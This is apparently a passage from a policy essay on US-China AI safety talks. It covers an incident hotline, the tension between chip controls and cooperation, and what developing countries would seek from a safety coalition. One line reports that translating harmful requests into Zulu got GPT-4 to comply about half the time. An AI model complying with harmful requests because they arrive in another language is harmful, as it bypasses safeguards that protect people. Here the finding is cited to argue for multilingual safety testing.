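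The channel is still mostly an idea. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Wang reports that the two sides also disagree about who decides that an incident is serious, and that China doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, writes in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel would need shared grades of risk, a list of reportable events, deadlines, and consequences for failing to report.

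The definition matters because a threshold based on deaths or damage would have excluded the Hugging Face breach. But if a similar agent had broken into a Chinese company, the Chinese government could have mistaken the breach for an attack by the US government, and a call within hours might have prevented retaliation.

A hotline also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments "need a habit of talking", and routine exchanges about small incidents would be an easy way to build one.

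### Do chip controls get in the way of safety talks?

Critics argue that denying China chips makes it less willing to cooperate. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", and cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. A country that believes its rival wants to keep it behind for good may suspect that safety rules serve the same aim.

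To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips China has and where they are. American officials could use the same information to find smuggled chips and choose which suppliers to sanction. China would be foolish to share this information while the embargo lasted, unless the agreement protected it.

Supporters reply that the chip controls make safety talks possible. In their view, the controls protect the lead that gives American companies time for testing, and they give the United States something to offer in those talks. Supporters also argue that a government that doubts it can win a race has more reason to agree to limit the race.

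The history of arms control gives both sides some support. In 1979 NATO decided to place new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, returned in 1985, and signed a treaty banning all missiles of that class in 1987. Pressure may have helped, but the treaty came eight years after NATO's decision, and Amodei's window is three to five years.

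So far, chip controls haven't stopped the talks. The US trade representative said the controls were not on the September agenda, and China took part less than two weeks after an American advisory accused six Chinese companies of copying models. Washington tightened its rules on rented computing power just before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. But neither side has had to give anything up yet. If the US keeps denying China chips, the two countries could probably still share test methods and incident reports, but they probably wouldn't agree to inspections of data centres.

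Leaving chips off the agenda also means the United States gets nothing in return for easing its chip controls. If Congress passes the chip bills now in the defence bill, a president would have less freedom to relax the controls in exchange for inspections. Congress could fix this by letting the president suspend specific restrictions under a verified safety agreement, subject to congressional approval.

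### What countries without frontier developers would want

Ryan points out that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits. Yet many have hospitals with little spare capacity, weak cyber defences and economies that depend on a few digital platforms. The coalition also needs their help, because people who smuggle chips or copy models look for countries with lax checks. It would have to offer developing countries something in return for enforcing its rules.

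**Access** would matter most to many countries outside the group. Their banks and power companies would want early warning of flaws in software they use, and a promise that the United States would not cut off their access to AI models without notice. China's competing offer of open-weight models is strong because nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. The coalition could match part of that offer by publishing tested open-weight models of its own.

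**Computing power** would be relatively cheap to share. Two thousand H100s at $30,000 each would cost $60 million, plus buildings and electricity. Universities and health services could use them for local-language models and research. Training the 400-billion-parameter example model on them would take about three years, so sharing a cluster this size would not create another frontier developer.

Sharing **testing expertise** would benefit both sides. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 complied with about half of harmful requests translated into Zulu, compared with about 1% in English. A testing team in London or Washington might never have tested requests in Zulu. Kenya already belongs to the international network of testing bodies, and the coalition could pay for more countries to train staff and run tests in their own languages.

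**A vote** would be the hardest thing for the coalition to grant. If every country had an equal vote, countries without developers could impose costs that fall almost entirely on American companies. If only developers' home countries could vote, the other countries would have little reason to comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a useful compromise. Its member states elect a 36-seat council, with 11 seats for the countries most important in air transport, 12 for others that contribute most to air navigation, and 13 to ensure that every region is represented.

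An AI body could divide its seats among countries with frontier developers, countries that supply chips or host large data centres, and the rest of the world. All of them could vote on testing and incident standards, while only the countries that supply chips would decide on chip exports. China could then help set the standards without getting a veto over chip exports.
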